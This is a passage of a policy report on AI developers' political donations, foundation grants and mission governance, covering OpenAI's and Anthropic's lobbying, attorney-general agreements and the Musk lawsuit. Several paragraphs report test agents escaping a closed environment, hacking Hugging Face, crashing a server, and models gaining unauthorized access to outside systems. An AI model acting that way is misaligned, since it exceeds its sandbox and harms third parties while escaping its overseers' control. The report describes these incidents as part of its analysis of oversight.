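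OpenAI also promised in June to make its case "directly, transparently, and in our own name". By late September it was one of several backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that will work with local politicians on standards for data centers and try to prevent bans on building them. The Alliance is not a super PAC, so backing it is compatible with the wording of the June statement, but OpenAI will be making its case on data centers partly in another group's name.

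### How OpenAI's staff responded

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of the June statement on the day it came out, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a report based on internal Slack messages. In *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, Stan (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that some employees were already unhappy and saw the donations as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block AI regulation.

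About ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time", according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). He did not announce this publicly, and the New York Times first reported it on September 30.

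Meanwhile, his staff had started giving to the other side. In July a group of them pooled more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that tech workers and unions had launched the month before to counter Leading the Future. The new super PAC had $5 million (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that the company's most generous political donors had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him.

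The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's change of mind. If that is right, this is one of the better examples of employees holding a leader to an organization's professed ideals. It also complicates the theory that staff who own shares will push a developer toward profit. Lovely points out that AI researchers are scarce, which gives them leverage over their employers, and here they used it in favor of regulation. But they gave up little by doing so, because nobody was asking them to accept a lower share price.

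The effect was also limited. Brockman gave distraction as his reason and did not say the group's aims were wrong, although he had told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of its spending. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and could operate without the rest, since Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders had given it $50 million.

In October Brockman signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump on OpenAI's behalf, promising to work with independent auditors. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, contrasted this with Leading the Future's opposition to rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The group was helping candidates including Andy Barr, a Republican running for the Senate in Kentucky who supports federal preemption. Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance accused industry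 leaders of paying "lip service" to regulation because they could see what the public wanted. Brockman had written in 2025 that being in favor of AI did not mean being against regulation, and a spokesperson for Leading the Future said it wanted a strong national framework. These positions can be consistent if a person prefers voluntary promises now and a single federal law later, which is also the combination that would restrict OpenAI least in the meantime.

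### Anthropic and Public First Action

Anthropic gave its money openly as a company. On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced $20 million for Public First Action, a new 501(c)(4) group that Republican and Democratic strategists lead together. Anthropic wrote that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", and that vast resources had gone to organizations on the other side. The group would press for four things:

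- transparency from the companies that build the most powerful models
- a strong federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards
- export controls on AI chips
- targeted regulation of AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

On July 21 Anthropic (2026) gave the group another $20 million. It pointed to Claude Mythos Preview and argued that transparency laws were no longer enough, as Amodei had in June. The $40 million total is about 25 times what Anthropic reported spending on federal lobbying in the first quarter of the year, but only about 0.1% of the company's revenue for the first nine months.

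Anthropic justified the first gift by saying that AI companies should help ensure the technology serves "the public good, not just their own interests". It said the policies were not for its own benefit, since effective governance would mean more scrutiny of companies like Anthropic. It also denied, as Amodei had in 2025, that the policies were meant to hold back smaller developers.

The claim about whether Anthropic benefits from these policies is partly right. Anthropic would face more rules if Congress regulated cyber and biological risks, and it would have to follow many sets of rules if state laws stayed in force. Transparency rules like SB 53 would cost it little. Export controls are the clear exception because they would also weaken its Chinese competitors. It would have been accurate to say that some of these policies would cost Anthropic money and at least one would probably help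 it.

#### What the ban on election spending achieves

Anthropic said in its July announcement that Public First Action could use both gifts only for public education and policy work, and not to influence the election of any candidate. Anthropic had not mentioned this restriction in its February announcement. The restriction matters because the group has ties to three super PACs that back candidates who favor AI safeguards, as Axios reported when Anthropic made the second gift.

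A restriction of this kind governs only that donor's money and may not change what the recipient does overall. Suppose an advocacy group has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on education and half on campaigns. A company then gives it $20 million for education alone. The group can pay for all its educational work from the new gift and put the other $20 million into campaigns, doubling its campaign spending while honoring the restriction.

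Tax law makes the effect stronger. A 501(c)(4) group cannot have campaigning as its main activity, which lawyers commonly take to mean that campaigning must be less than half of what the group does. Every extra dollar for education therefore raises the amount it may legally spend on elections.

How far this applies to Public First Action depends on how much it has raised from other donors, and it does not publish its donors. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead the group, has said they include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X. If the group had hardly any other money, the restriction would work as Anthropic describes. Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing the grant agreement and asking the group to report how much it spends on education and on campaigns, and the source of each sum.

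Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PACs, which can spend it on elections. Critics faulted Brockman for the same arrangement, in which a company stays out of campaigns while one of its leaders funds them. Amodei gave far less than Brockman, and his giving matched Anthropic's published position on preemption, so officials who treated it as Anthropic's view would not have been misled. Still, Anthropic could benefit from the gratitude of candidates the network helped while truthfully saying that none of its own money had paid for a campaign advertisement.

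| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Can it pay for campaigns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million, out of an expected $50 million | Yes |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million | Yes |
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Leading the Future | $50 million | Yes |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | No, under the terms of the gift |
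| Dario Amodei | Public First super PACs | $1 million | Yes |
| OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | More than $200,000 | Yes |

### What the two networks spent and won

Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Announced totals can include promises, as the Brockmans' missing $25 million shows, so spending is a better guide. By June the network had spent $23.5 million on dozens of races and had also paid into a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida (WYSU, 2026). Over the whole cycle, AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

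Much of the money went into the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Stan's figures for the race are slightly higher, at more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future and about $15 million from Public First.

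Bores lost, and neither network got the result it had paid for. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed a candidate but not the policy it opposed. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, but its candidate lost. Piper thought the attacks had helped Bores, who gained support after Leading the Future began to target him.

Leading the Future borrowed its method from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 a crypto network called Fairshake built up a very large fund and used it to punish candidates who wanted strict rules and reward friendly ones in both parties. Lehane had helped create that network too. The method seems to work best when few voters care about the subject, because candidates then lose little by giving the donors what they want. By 2026 many voters did care about AI. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public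 Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data center construction.

The networks became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

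Most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races also lost. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centers helped decide key races. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although the Republicans it supported had also done badly.

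Other counts include money from the cryptocurrency industry. Molly White, who runs the tracker, found that the side backed by AI and crypto super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The losing campaigns had received $74.7 million of that money and the winning ones $28.3 million (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). The super PACs could still boast of high success rates because they had also backed many candidates who were certain to win (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

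None of this shows that the money lost anyone votes. The networks' Republicans were running in a bad year for their party, and many might have lost even without AI donors' support. The election results also don't show whose reading of the mission was right. But Altman had already said in October, before the vote, that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million in the bank, and legislators who expect to face voters in 2028 know it can spend that money.

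The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, objects to both networks. The center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts giving by AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups at more than $180 million. The center argues that money on this scale drowns out ordinary citizens' concerns, and that officials mostly hear what a few rich companies want. It counts Anthropic's gifts alongside those of Andreessen and Horowitz. Grouping them is unfair as a description of their policies, since the two sides want different laws. But the complaint about who gets heard applies to Anthropic too, because it says the public should shape AI and spent $40 million on persuading the public.

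### Foundation grants and the independence of critics

Election money can change who writes the laws. A charity cannot fund campaigns and may lobby only a little, but its grants can change who advises officials by paying for the researchers, advocates and community groups they consult. If those groups depend on funding from a developer, or from people who own part of one, they may avoid criticizing it even if no one asks them to.

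The best evidence on how corporate grants affect policy debates comes from other industries. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), the economist Marianne Bertrand and four colleagues studied companies' gifts to nonprofits and the comments that both sent to US regulators between 2003 and 2016. Shortly after a company donated to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When a company's grantees had commented, regulators discussed the final rule in terms more like the company's own.

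Companies may simply give to groups that already agree with them. Even then, a regulator who does not know about the grant could mistake an ally's letter for an independent opinion. The study covers only what nonprofits said. Silence is much harder to measure, because a group that decides not to publish a critical report leaves no comment to count.

#### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has three programs, none of them for policy advocacy. One uses AI to speed up the search for treatments and cures, one supports technical work on AI's risks under the name "AI Resilience", and one helps community groups and charities use AI. In September 2026 the foundation published announcements about voice technology, public health data and AI forecasts for small farmers.

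The OpenAI Foundation has committed large sums but has not yet given most of the money. When OpenAI's restructuring closed in October 2025, the Foundation committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience, with no deadline. That December it gave $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits, and in March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. US private foundations generally must pay out about 5% of their assets each year. That rule does not cover the OpenAI Foundation, which has the tax status of a public charity, but 5% of its original $130 billion stake would be $6.5 billion.

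Grants for farmers and disease research are unlikely to silence anyone, because few of the recipients would otherwise be writing about AI law. The other two programs carry more of that risk. People who work on AI's dangers are best placed to judge OpenAI's models, and some of them will now be able to apply for grants from a foundation whose wealth depends on sales of those models. Community nonprofits had also criticized OpenAI, and dozens in California had urged the state's attorney general to protect the charity's assets during the restructuring.

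In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticized it, asking about their funding, among other things, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. It said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that this "doesn't seem great". The company sent the subpoenas and the charity makes the grants, but both have the same mission, and most of the charity's directors also sit on the company's board. A small nonprofit could reasonably wonder whether criticizing the company would affect its chances of getting a grant from the charity.

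In its public answer, the Foundation says that building systems that benefit humanity "also means preparing for the challenges advanced AI brings", and that it exists to do both. Paul Christiano's appointment to its board makes this somewhat more credible. But grantees funded to work on AI's risks may still be nervous about naming OpenAI. Long grants, a written promise that criticism will not affect renewal, and outside reviewers who choose the recipients would address that worry more directly.

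#### The shares that Anthropic and its founders have promised

Anthropic's giving could eventually far exceed its political donations. The Campaign Legal Center put the company's value at close to $1 trillion in September. At that price, the 5% of its stock that Anthropic has pledged to a public benefit fund would be worth almost $50 billion, more than a thousand times what it gave Public First Action. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that Anthropic would match them.

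Many of those employees came from the AI safety community, so some of the money will probably go to groups they know, including groups that assess Anthropic or lobby on the same bills. A safety organization could then get much of its budget from people whose wealth depends on Anthropic's share price. This could discourage it from criticizing the company even if nobody threatened it, because its director would know which donors had friends there.

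Employee giving may create less pressure than a single corporate foundation would, because employees choose their own causes, disagree with one another, and in some cases are likely to support the company's critics, as OpenAI's staff did. Shares already given away also no longer make the donor richer when the price rises. Amodei presents the pledges as a duty that wealthy people owe to a society in which AI may concentrate wealth to a dangerous degree. That is a serious reason to give, but it does not address the dependence that the gifts may create.

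#### Coefficient Giving

The most important independent funder in this field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has paid for much of the research and training that Washington relies on for AI policy, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, work at the RAND Corporation, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies.

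Open Philanthropy has close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for years, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Open Philanthropy once had similar ties to OpenAI, and its $30 million grant in 2017 came with a board seat for Karnofsky. Politico reported in 2023 that critics feared the Horizon fellowships would steer Congress toward focusing on catastrophic risks and adopting rules that suited the leading developers.

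Coefficient Giving has largely responded to such concerns with disclosure. When it announced the 2017 grant, it said Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz has also reportedly moved Anthropic shares worth about $500 million into a nonprofit so he would not profit personally.

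Some of Coefficient Giving's grantees have not kept quiet. The Center for AI Safety received millions of dollars in 2022 and 2023 from the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, and in November 2026 it led the campaign that called Anthropic unsafe. This is good evidence against the theory that a grant simply buys silence, but weaker evidence about small groups, which cannot as easily replace a funder they have annoyed. Disclosing grants helps officials, who can discount a grantee's advice, but it does not ease the pressure on a researcher deciding whether to publish something a funder might dislike. Donations from Anthropic's employees could make small groups less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but would tie more of their income to the success of one developer.

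## Who can hold a developer to its mission

A critic with secure funding can show that a developer has broken a promise, but it usually takes someone with power over the company to enforce it. The theory of aspirational talk predicts that a stated ideal will help such people. Several tested this prediction in 2025 and 2026, mostly against OpenAI, because its charitable origins give outsiders legal rights that nobody has against Anthropic.

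### What two attorneys general obtained

State attorneys general can act for the public more directly than anyone else. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities. The Delaware Department of Justice noted that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state, wherever they are incorporated.

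In October 2025 both offices agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for a list of commitments. California's list is a contract of 28 numbered paragraphs, the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Neither side can end it alone, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute, but it sets no penalty for a breach. By the fall of 2026, court testimony and reviews by critics had shown how some of the main commitments were working:

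| What OpenAI promised | How it stood in fall 2026 |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | The rule is in the company's certificate, but outsiders cannot see how directors apply it |
| A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release | The committee had formally asked for two delays |
| The nonprofit must approve any change to the company's mission, and the attorney general gets 21 days' notice | No known attempt to change it |
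| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | No public sign of staff who work on overseeing the company |
| Within a year, a second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Paul Christiano joined on September 9 |
| The company reports publicly every year on its progress toward the mission | No report had appeared by September |

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the restructuring a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan, though still contrary to its charitable mission. OpenAI's charitable status therefore gave outsiders real influence over the company when it needed their consent, but they have found that status harder to use since.

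California Attorney General Bonta might hesitate to punish OpenAI because the state wants the company to prosper and he has taken credit for keeping it there. The first commitment in the agreement is about keeping OpenAI's headquarters in California, and the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists this among his gains. Bonta did sue OpenAI a year later, however.

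Bonta's consent also depended on OpenAI having told him all the important facts. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, tried to use this condition by sending Bonta a letter that asked him to investigate whether OpenAI had withheld details about a contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026). OpenAI signed the $20 billion contract about two months after the agreement. Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in Cerebras. If OpenAI was already planning the deal and didn't tell Bonta, he could argue that he was no longer bound by his consent. If OpenAI was not yet planning it, the directors' shares would raise a question about conflicts of interest but not about the agreement.

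None of the 28 paragraphs mentions lobbying. Under the closest rule, directors may consider only the mission on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". A bill that forced OpenAI to let outsiders test its models would seem to raise such an issue, in which case the directors could not oppose it merely because complying would be expensive. But the rule binds the board, while executives normally decide what to write to legislators. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never said publicly how it interprets "safety and security".

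Bonta could use his office's quarterly meetings with the company to ask what its lobbyists are requesting. He would have trouble doing more, because the First Amendment protects a company's right to petition the government, even for something that contradicts its mission.

### Nine people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the board of the company they oversee. If the company wanted to release a profitable model early, those nine would be reviewing their own decision.

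The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by a group of critics in October 2026, gave OpenAI a poor grade on nonprofit control. The critics said OpenAI had met the minimum requirement "but not the intent", and that Christiano's appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, looked like public relations. The complaint about intent is better aimed at the agreement, which required one more separate director. OpenAI met that requirement by appointing Christiano, who has spent his career on AI safety. The attorneys general could have demanded a majority of separate directors if they had wanted one.

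The report card is also unfair about safety teams. It says OpenAI has dissolved four since the restructuring, but by its own account the closures took place over roughly two years, so some must have happened before the restructuring.

The other recent appointments are better evidence for the critics. In July OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer, to both boards. The agreement calls for a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but lets that board decide who is independent.

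When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. His claim overlooks the nonprofit's firing of Altman in 2023, though Altman's return within days tends to support it. Stronger evidence against the claim came in May 2026, when Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay and met no resistance. Requests for more information had also held up other models. Kolter did not need a majority of separate directors to make these requests, because the committee has its own powers.

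The committee faced its hardest test that summer, when OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 and advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4 the agents brought down one of OpenAI's own servers, which staff repaired before restarting the tests on July 7.

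It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. Its members are part-time directors, and they could not have stopped the tests without knowing about them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified in May that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". If most directors share his view, the committee may be slow to raise questions on its own.

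### The lawsuit that came too late

Elon Musk, who had donated $38 million to OpenAI, asked a federal court to decide whether it had betrayed its mission. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion to a charitable trust.

After a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours on May 18, 2026 to find that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust.

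Each side described the result in its own favor. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the decision substantive and said the facts were that OpenAI is "a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization", according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury made no finding on whether that was true. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said the evidence of a breach was strong and that he planned to appeal. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and plenty of evidence supported the jury's answer. Murray and Andhov expect an appeal court to consider only the timing.

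The dispute over whether Musk sued OpenAI too late shows why lawsuits are badly suited to mission drift. OpenAI argued that he could have sued once it created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's investment in 2023, which he said removed the caps on profit. A plaintiff who sues at the first small step has little evidence of a breach, because the organization can still say that the change serves its mission. But if the plaintiff waits until the change is unmistakable, a court may find that the time limit for suing began years earlier.

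Few people can sue to enforce a developer's mission. A donor has some claim to influence how a charity uses the money, but the public has none, even though the mission names it. Elon Musk, the donor with the most at stake in OpenAI, had also founded a competitor, which let OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, present the case as an attempt at sabotage. California's attorney general is better placed to sue, because state law gives the office ten years to enforce a charitable trust.

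Musk's case did help other critics by putting people under oath. It produced Kolter's and Taylor's testimony and details of Altman's stakes, worth more than $2 billion, in companies that do business with OpenAI. EyesOnOpenAI drew on the case in its letter to Bonta. A victory for Musk would have changed who controlled OpenAI, but the new owners would still have been free to lobby Congress for whatever they liked.

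### Stockholders, once the shares trade

Stockholders can sue a Delaware public benefit corporation over how its directors balance profit and public benefit only if together they own at least 2% of its shares. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

The exception for listed companies greatly lowers the stake needed to sue a developer as large as Anthropic. When the company was private and worth close to $1 trillion, shareholders needed 2% of it, or about $20 billion in stock. Its shares began trading on November 19, and about 24,000 shares, worth about $2 million at the offering price of $83, are now enough. OpenAI is still private, and 2% of its $852 billion valuation is about $17 billion, so only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few other large investors could sue. Anthropic's listing therefore gave thousands of investors the right to defend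 its mission in court, though many people had expected the listing to weaken that mission.

Stockholders who sued would probably lose. The law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. A stockholder who objected to Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have to show that no sensible director could have thought the bill struck a fair balance, and the company could reply that a weak law was better than none. An investor who cared only about profit could also sue over Anthropic's support for a strict law, but would face the same obstacle.

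Courts have rarely had to decide how far this protection goes. ABC News names the glasses seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva as other publicly traded public benefit corporations, all far smaller than Anthropic. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

A stockholder resolution would address lobbying more directly. Investors in other listed companies have often proposed that management fully disclose its lobbying. Anthropic's investors could propose the same, but the founders could use their special share to defeat it.

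### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has much the same role as OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, whereas most of the Foundation's directors also owe duties to OpenAI's investors. But the trustees act mainly by choosing Anthropic's directors, and they cannot halt a model's release, as OpenAI's safety committee can.

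When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause, the policy's rules required the board to consult the Trust but not to get its agreement. OpenAI has less freedom with its Charter, which it promised both attorneys general it would keep publishing. However, the California agreement identifies the Charter by its web address and does not specify whether OpenAI may edit the text.

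As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, but the Trust would take over once enough founders had left. That is a sensible time to need trustees, because the people who wrote the mission would be gone, but the arrangement leaves the founders to police themselves during the years when they expect the most dangerous models to arrive. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

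No public official supervises the Trust on humanity's behalf. The Trust exists to restrain the interests of the company and its stockholders, but the lawyers who helped design it wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce its terms, as could groups of stockholders that had held enough stock for long enough.

The Trust could influence lobbying only through the board, for example if the directors it chose insisted on approving positions on major bills. Amodei says he had not read the draft bill that his staff took to Congress, so the trustees probably had not read it either.

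### Critics, and OpenAI's subpoenas

Critics and employees have no formal power over a developer, but they can object to anything it does, including its lobbying. Anthropic promised to rewrite its bill after critics attacked the leaked draft, and Brockman stopped funding Leading the Future after his staff complained. It therefore matters whether a company can frighten critics off.

During its fight with Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits (legally ordered them to hand over evidence), including Encode, which had opposed the company's restructuring and campaigned for California's SB 53. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to his home one evening and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill. He accused the company of using the fight as a pretext to intimidate its opponents. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog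 group, said OpenAI asked for a list of everyone the group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. Both groups denied that Musk was funding them.

Jason Kwon, responding for OpenAI, said that Encode had itself entered the case by filing a brief supporting Musk's side, that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was behind it, and that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. OpenAI had already expressed similar suspicion in its May 2025 letter to Bonta, where it remarked that some of its critics' legal arguments were the ones Musk was making in court.

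Kwon's argument justifies asking whether Musk paid for Encode's brief, but not asking about SB 53, a bill that had no bearing on whether OpenAI had misused a donation. The company was using a lawsuit about its own mission to look into its opponents' lobbying. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small nonprofit that received such a demand had to pay lawyers and worry about exposing its contacts.

These groups kept speaking out after the subpoenas. Calvin co-wrote Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review, and the Midas Project accused OpenAI that same month of breaking California law. Any groups that became more cautious would not have announced it, so nobody can count them.

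OpenAI has also tried to use its charitable status against its rivals. After The New Yorker reported alleged collusion between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Chris Lehane said such conduct could harm the nonprofit and money meant for the public, and he pointed to Bonta as the state's top law enforcement officer, according to The Sacramento Bee. Both a company and its opponents can cite its public mission when they ask the authorities to act against each other.

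### Promises as evidence

California uses a developer's words more effectively by treating its safety statements as claims that can be false. Under SB 53, the state can penalize a large developer for not following its own published safety framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not published them.

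The law may also have encouraged OpenAI to promise less. In its existing Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised to stop developing any model that reached certain critical capabilities and to work with outside evaluators. In May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls this a watered-down version of the earlier framework. The new framework omits the promise to stop, says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, and mostly covers released models. The state can penalize OpenAI for violating it, while the Preparedness Framework remains voluntary. OpenAI has still acted on the Preparedness Framework, pausing some training and testing in 2026 when its Astra model approached a critical level of hacking ability.

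Bonta went further on November 16, when he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office), he alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments under constant monitoring, while knowing its safeguards were inadequate and ignoring its own policies. The suit relies on California laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business, charitable or not. Bonta wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

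The complaint casts doubt on how much the 2025 agreement has achieved. OpenAI had promised Bonta's office regular meetings and timely information about its operations. His lawyers now say that the company answered their subpoenas with a "smattering of publicly available information", and that it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents before admitting that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. The complaint also names the Foundation, which was meant to check the company, as a defendant.

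In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The problem does extend beyond OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, has demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies.

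If Bonta wins on deception, it will be because OpenAI made specific claims about its current practice. The mission statement could not have supported such a case, since nobody can prove that AGI will fail to benefit humanity. This only partly supports the theory of aspirational talk. Outsiders can hold a company to its words, but the legal risk comes from specific promises, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to keep its broad ideal and make fewer specific promises.

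The pressure has changed at least one of OpenAI's policy positions. In 2025 the company asked Governor Newsom for relief from SB 53. After the Hugging Face attack, it wrote to him asking for a stronger law with shutdown controls and independent audits. Both were in SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed in 2024. Its mission stayed the same throughout, so the attack and the scrutiny that followed explain the change better.

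## Does mission language persuade officials and the public?

California's attorney general can quote OpenAI's statements in court whether or not anybody believed them. But critics who think missions win acceptance for policy positions have to show that officials or voters agree to a company's request more readily because the company says it works for humanity. No published experiment seems to test this with an AI developer. The closest research is on carmakers, consumer groups and clothing brands, so applying it to OpenAI or Anthropic takes a lot of guesswork.

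### How people judge who gets a hearing

Rasmussen and Reher's *Public opinion towards interest groups* draws on survey experiments with 9,357 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about invented decisions by their own legislature on tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and on limits to sugar in drinks. The descriptions randomly varied whether lawmakers had heard from equal numbers of businesses and cause groups (environmental or consumer organizations), had heard from more of one than the other, or had invited neither. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the process was fair, democratic and attentive to everyone with a stake.

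People gave the highest ratings to balanced hearings. Ratings fell by 0.33 points when cause groups outnumbered businesses, by 0.49 points when businesses outnumbered cause groups, and by almost one point when lawmakers heard neither. People therefore minded business dominance only 0.16 points more than cause-group dominance, and they minded either imbalance much less than lawmakers hearing from neither group. Officials probably don't offend the public just by consulting AI developers.

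Participants' beliefs about the groups mattered more. Before the experiment, the British and American participants said how rich they thought each kind of group was and how well it represented society. People who saw little difference between businesses and cause groups hardly cared which of them dominated a hearing. People who thought businesses were much richer, or much less representative, rated hearings dominated by businesses 0.8 to 1 point lower than hearings dominated by cause groups.

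A company that says it works for all of humanity is claiming to represent society, and someone who believed it might object less when its lobbyists fill the witness table. But the claim does not make a company as rich as OpenAI or Anthropic look poorer. Participants also already held these beliefs before the experiments, so the results cannot show that persuading someone of a company's good intentions would change the rating.

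One result was that when lawmakers had heard too little from one side, giving that side the policy it wanted generally did not restore people's faith in the process. If the public judges AI lawmaking the same way, asking for good laws will not be enough to make people accept a developer's role in it.

Similar experiments agree only in part. Beyers and Arras found that people thought European Union agencies less legitimate when the agencies consulted only businesses than when they consulted only consumer organizations. Terwel and colleagues asked students about a fictional advisory body on carbon capture and storage. The students also preferred both sides to have a voice, but did not care which side dominated.

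### What moves officials

Politicians may react differently from the public because they constantly hear from lobbyists. In a 2024 experiment, interest groups influenced politicians less than public opinion did, and mainly swayed those who already leaned their way. Left-wing politicians were the most responsive to civil society groups. If a mission makes a developer resemble a civil society group, it should help most with politicians who already listen to such groups, many of whom are suspicious of large companies.

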